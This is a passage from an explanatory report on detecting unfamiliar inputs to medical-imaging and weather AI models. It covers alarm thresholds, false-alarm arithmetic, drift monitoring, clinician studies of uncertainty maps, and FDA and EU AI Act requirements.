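| 20 | 53 | 4 (7%) | 67 | 18 (27%) |
| 5 | 51 | 1 (2%) | 54 | 5 (8%) |
| 1 | 50 | 0.2 (0.4%) | 51 | 0.9 (2%) |

The number of alarms hardly falls with the better detector, because normal scans cause most of them. If one scan in 1,000 is unfamiliar, 98% of that detector's alarms are still false, and staff may stop paying attention to them.

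The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does the same kind of calculation for an imaginary heart-screening program in its draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The example assumes that 20% of patients have the disease and that the program detects 84% of them and correctly clears 83% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, the program would give 168 correct alarms and 136 false ones, or about 0.8 false alarms for each correct one. If only 2% of patients had the disease, the same program would give about ten false alarms for each correct one.

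A stricter threshold helps a good detector much more than a poor one. If the scores of normal and unfamiliar scans follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the better detector's miss rate from 8% to about 23%. That detector then gives about 25 alarms per 1,000 scans, 15 of them for unfamiliar scans. The weaker detector would miss 94% of unfamiliar scans and give 11 alarms, only one of them for an unfamiliar scan.

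Out-of-distribution inputs are even rarer in weather forecasting. A centre that issues four forecasts a day makes 1,460 a year, so a 5% false-alarm rate means about 73 false alarms a year. If unprecedented conditions occur once a year, at most one alarm in 74 is right.

### Setting the threshold and watching for drift

A threshold set on the developer's test data may give a different false-alarm rate elsewhere. If a hospital's normal scans score half a standard deviation higher than the developer's, a threshold meant to flag 5% of them will flag about 13%. The hospital would get 123 false alarms a week instead of 49.

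Hospitals can avoid this by setting the threshold on their own scans, but they need a lot of them. With 100 normal scans and a threshold that flags five, the actual false-alarm rate could easily be from 2% to 10%. With 1,000 normal scans and the same share flagged, the range narrows to about 4–6%. A hospital that can't label its scans as normal or unfamiliar could instead decide how many alarms a week its staff can handle and set the threshold to match.

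In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they chose their thresholds. If users can change an alert threshold, manufacturers should also describe who may change it and whether the setting applies to a patient, a site or a whole hospital network. In the draft's hypothetical example, each site first runs the program for a month on some of its patients to measure local performance. Scans from that month could also be used to set an uncertainty threshold.

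The threshold also needs rechecking, because scanners, software and patients change. Suppose a software update raises every scan's score by half a standard deviation. The alarm would still pass 87% of the updated scanner's images, so it would be almost useless for judging individual images. But the average score of 100 scans normally varies by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so the update would shift it by five times its usual variation. A hospital with 200 scans a day could notice this within a day. An uncertainty score too weak to flag single scans may therefore still work well for monitoring drift.

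Such a monitor doesn't need correct answers, which may take weeks to arrive or never arrive. But it can't detect a change that the networks have learned to ignore, so it makes sense to also track brightness and other properties of the input. The draft suggests monitoring shifts in the input data, changes in the patient population, and corrupted data such as missing values or duplicate records. Its hypothetical program calculates its performance only every six months and sends an email if the result is outside the expected range. At 1,000 scans a week, about 26,000 scans could pass before anyone noticed a problem.

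### Cheap checks of the input

Some unfamiliar scans are easy to identify without looking at the image, because medical image files normally have a header that records the scanner, its settings and often the use of a contrast agent. Software can compare these entries with a list of what the training data contained. If the headers were complete and correct, checking the scanner's name would have identified all the scans from new CT scanners, most of which the ensemble and the histogram both missed. A new scanner doesn't always cause errors, so it is more sensible to test the model on a batch of its scans than to reject each one.

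Checks of the input values are almost as easy to run. They include examining the brightness histogram for MRI, applying an upper brightness limit to detect metal on CT, and comparing weather data with the historical range and the previous forecast.

Simple methods may also be enough for images that plainly don't belong. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) examines whether deep learning is worth its complexity for screening out irrelevant images, and suggests that telling retinal photographs from other images may be relatively easy. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) describes a two-stage input check that was right on 99 of 100 images. Its only error was a false alarm on one of the 50 MRI scans. But the unfamiliar images were photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures,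 and the paper acknowledges that brain CT scans and corrupted MRI scans would be harder.

Uncertainty is most useful for catching what these checks can't detect, such as an object with ordinary brightness in a scan from a familiar machine. But an uncertainty detector adds false alarms of its own. Two independent detectors with false-alarm rates of 5% would together flag almost 10% of normal scans. To keep the total near 5%, the hospital has to lower each rate to 2.5%, which makes each detector miss more out-of-distribution scans.

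The combination can still come out ahead if the detectors respond to different things. Suppose 10 of the 20 unfamiliar scans differ across the whole image and the other 10 contain a small implant. For whole-image changes, assume the miss rates from the MRI challenges. For implants, assume that uncertainty misses 57%, as estimated for the stent test, and that the histogram flags them no more often than normal scans. With bell-curve scores and independent detectors, the results would be:

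| Detector | Whole-image changes found | Implants found | Total found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram alone | 9.2 | 0.5 | 9.7 | 49 |
| Uncertainty alone | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 49 |
| Both, with stricter thresholds | 8.8 | 3.3 | 12.1 | 48 |

Combining uncertainty with the histogram finds about a quarter more anomalous scans than the histogram alone, with the same number of false alarms. But if all 20 anomalous scans had whole-image changes, adding uncertainty would slightly reduce the number found. A hospital should therefore decide which anomalies it expects before it adds a detector. Checking the scanner's name causes almost no false alarms, so this check can run alongside the other detectors without requiring stricter thresholds.

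Measured gains from combining checks are smaller and come from related problems. Flagging empty outlines helped Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's random forest a little, and adding entropy slightly improved Le and colleagues' search for bad outlines. Neither result shows how much an epistemic map adds to checks of the header, the brightness and the physical range. To measure that, researchers would have to run the map and the checks on the same scans and hold the total number of false alarms fixed.

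### The cost of running it

Five of the six methods in the stent test took 42 to 55 seconds per case, or 12 to 15 hours for 1,000 cases. Less than a minute per case is fast enough for routine scans and probably for many urgent ones. With 1,000 predictions per scan, as in the synthetic tests, HyperDM would need about 53 hours.

Drawing two samples from each weight set instead of 20 would cut the time to about a tenth, but the epistemic map would include half of the aleatoric variance. Subtracting that share would remove the bias but not the extra noise.

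Access to the model may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. A hospital that buys finished software usually can't retrain it as an ensemble or attach a hyper-network, so the manufacturer generally has to provide any measure of disagreement between networks. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* argues for a separate detector that leaves the existing model unchanged, because retraining can be slow, expensive and subject to regulatory constraints. Header and brightness checks also leave the model unchanged.

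Forecast centres have stricter deadlines, because a forecast loses value with every hour of delay. But they already run ensembles to estimate the range of possible weather, so calculating the spread takes very little extra computation. Splitting the spread into parts need not require more forecasts either. Almeida and colleagues did this for Aardvark with 49 members, about as many as an ordinary ensemble of 50. To measure disagreement between separately trained networks, a centre would have to train and maintain several models, but it could divide the same 50 members among them.

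### How clinicians respond to uncertainty maps

An alarm needs a single score, because the software has to decide whether to interrupt the user. A map can then show the user where to look. Applying a threshold to each pixel doesn't replace the score, because a threshold that flags 5% of normal pixels would mark, on average, about 820 of the 16,384 pixels in a normal 128 × 128 image.

Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, tested how such maps affect experienced doctors. They trained ten networks on different subsets of 434 prostate cancer cases and mapped the standard deviation of the networks' predictions at each voxel. Four oncologists corrected outlines of the prostate and rectum in 35 new cases. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same outlines again with the map overlaid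 in colour on the scan.

Three of the oncologists worked faster with the map, by 14%, 15% and 33%, saving 0.7 to 2 minutes per case. The fourth gave only an estimate of seven minutes for both rounds. Part of the saving may come from practice, because everyone had already worked on the same cases without the map. Three oncologists found the map helpful and said, among other things, that it helped them find the regions of interest more quickly.

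The map also changed where the oncologists made corrections. They edited half as many voxels as before in the areas of lowest uncertainty. This saves effort if the networks are right there, but it would be dangerous if all ten had made the same mistake. Rogowski and colleagues measured the edits against the networks' own outlines, so their results don't show whether the skipped edits were needed. One comment from the oncologists was that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to make corrections outside the coloured areas.

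As a group, the oncologists were less confident in their final prostate outlines when they had the uncertainty map, although one became more confident in the outlines of both organs. Lower confidence isn't necessarily a drawback, since the map should sometimes make people doubt an outline.

In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of AI outlines on spinal MRI. With uncertainty information, their average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and the time per review fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust rose more among residents, who are still in training, from 2.8 to 3.7. The rise may not be an improvement, because average ratings don't show whether the physicians trusted the accurate outlines or the inaccurate ones.

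Both studies suggest that uncertainty information makes people work faster and, at least in some areas, rely more on the model. But an OOD alarm has to make people rely on the model less when a scan is unfamiliar. The prostate study couldn't test this, because all its cases came from one hospital and it excluded patients with metal hip implants. A direct test would include such patients among ordinary ones and compare how many serious errors clinicians miss with and without the alarm. It would also need many more ordinary scans than unfamiliar ones, because people may respond differently to an alarm that is usually false.

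Results from routine use would be even more convincing. The oncologists used their normal clinical software, but on test cases that didn't affect treatment. The brain-tumour framework with the two-stage check has a clinical interface, but its result from 100 images is weak evidence of how the alarm would perform over months of hospital work. The weather studies by Sun, Wessel, Van Velthoven, Almeida and their colleagues evaluate forecasts after the event and don't test how forecasters would respond to a warning about unfamiliar conditions.

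### After the alarm

An alarm is useful only if someone can do something better than accept the model's output. Gheiji and colleagues note that an uncertain prediction can prompt a second reading, more imaging or a confirmatory test, whereas a confident error may prompt no follow-up.

The time spent on second readings depends on the detector. If each check takes ten minutes, the detector that misses 81% of unfamiliar scans requires almost nine hours of checking per 1,000 scans and finds four unfamiliar ones, or one every 2.3 hours. The detector that misses 8% requires 11 hours but finds one every 37 minutes. *Deep learning (DL)‐based advancements in prostate cancer imaging* describes limiting this work by having physicians check only the regions where the model has low confidence.

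For a reconstructed scan, the software could also show the image from a conventional formula, which hasn't been trained on other patients' scans and so has no learned tendency to replace an implant or tumour with normal tissue. If the scan has few views, however, this image may be too poor to show whether such a feature is there, and the patient may need another scan with more views. The PET method of Leynes and colleagues is a rare case where the software can switch methods automatically, and only in the uncertain areas.

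A forecaster can compare the AI forecast with a physics-based one, which most large centres already produce, and investigate when the two differ widely. Automatically switching to the physics-based forecast in those cases would be a mistake, because the AI ensembles often did better on local heat records.

### What regulators ask for

The FDA draft never names OOD detection, but it covers much of what an alarm would do. In it, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe any quality checks on the input, to test robustness to foreseeable input changes where the risk justifies it, and to provide information about the uncertainty of the output. This uncertainty is broader than epistemic uncertainty. For example, the draft suggests repeatability studies, which test whether repeated measurements of the same patient give the same result, but a program could be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong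 about every implant. The draft mentions anomaly detection by name only as a defence against data tampering.

The draft also warns that a program can look more accurate by rejecting difficult cases as "low quality", which applies directly to OOD alarms. Suppose program A rejects 10% of scans and is right on 95% of the rest, while program B rejects 1% and is right on 92% of the rest. A appears better, but if each program would have been wrong on every scan it rejected, A is right on only 86% of all scans and B on 91%. The FDA recommends reporting both the share of rejected cases and this worst-case result.

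The imaginary heart program displays an error message when a recording doesn't meet its technical requirements. Its validation study excludes patients with pacemakers, but its stated purpose covers patients over 22 without mentioning pacemakers. A hospital would need something other than the technical check to notice patients with pacemakers.

The guidance's recommendations are not legally binding, and the FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices allowed on the market because they are equivalent to an existing one. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. The FDA (2026) has also asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are in use.

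The EU's AI Act is a binding law, but its requirements are more general. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life, and should be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Their instructions must state their accuracy. The page's summary doesn't mention OOD detection or set a miss rate, and it says the technical solution should depend on the system's risks and context. An OOD alarm could help a manufacturer show that its system is robust, but so could a model that handles unfamiliar scans correctly without one.

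*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. More precise standards may follow, because the Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness.

The duties don't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. For those under Annex I, which covers products that other EU safety laws already regulate, they start on 2 August 2028. Medical devices would normally fall under Annex I. But Wery's *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* (2026) lists the removal of double regulation among the changes agreed that year, so some of a device maker's duties may come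 from medical device law instead.
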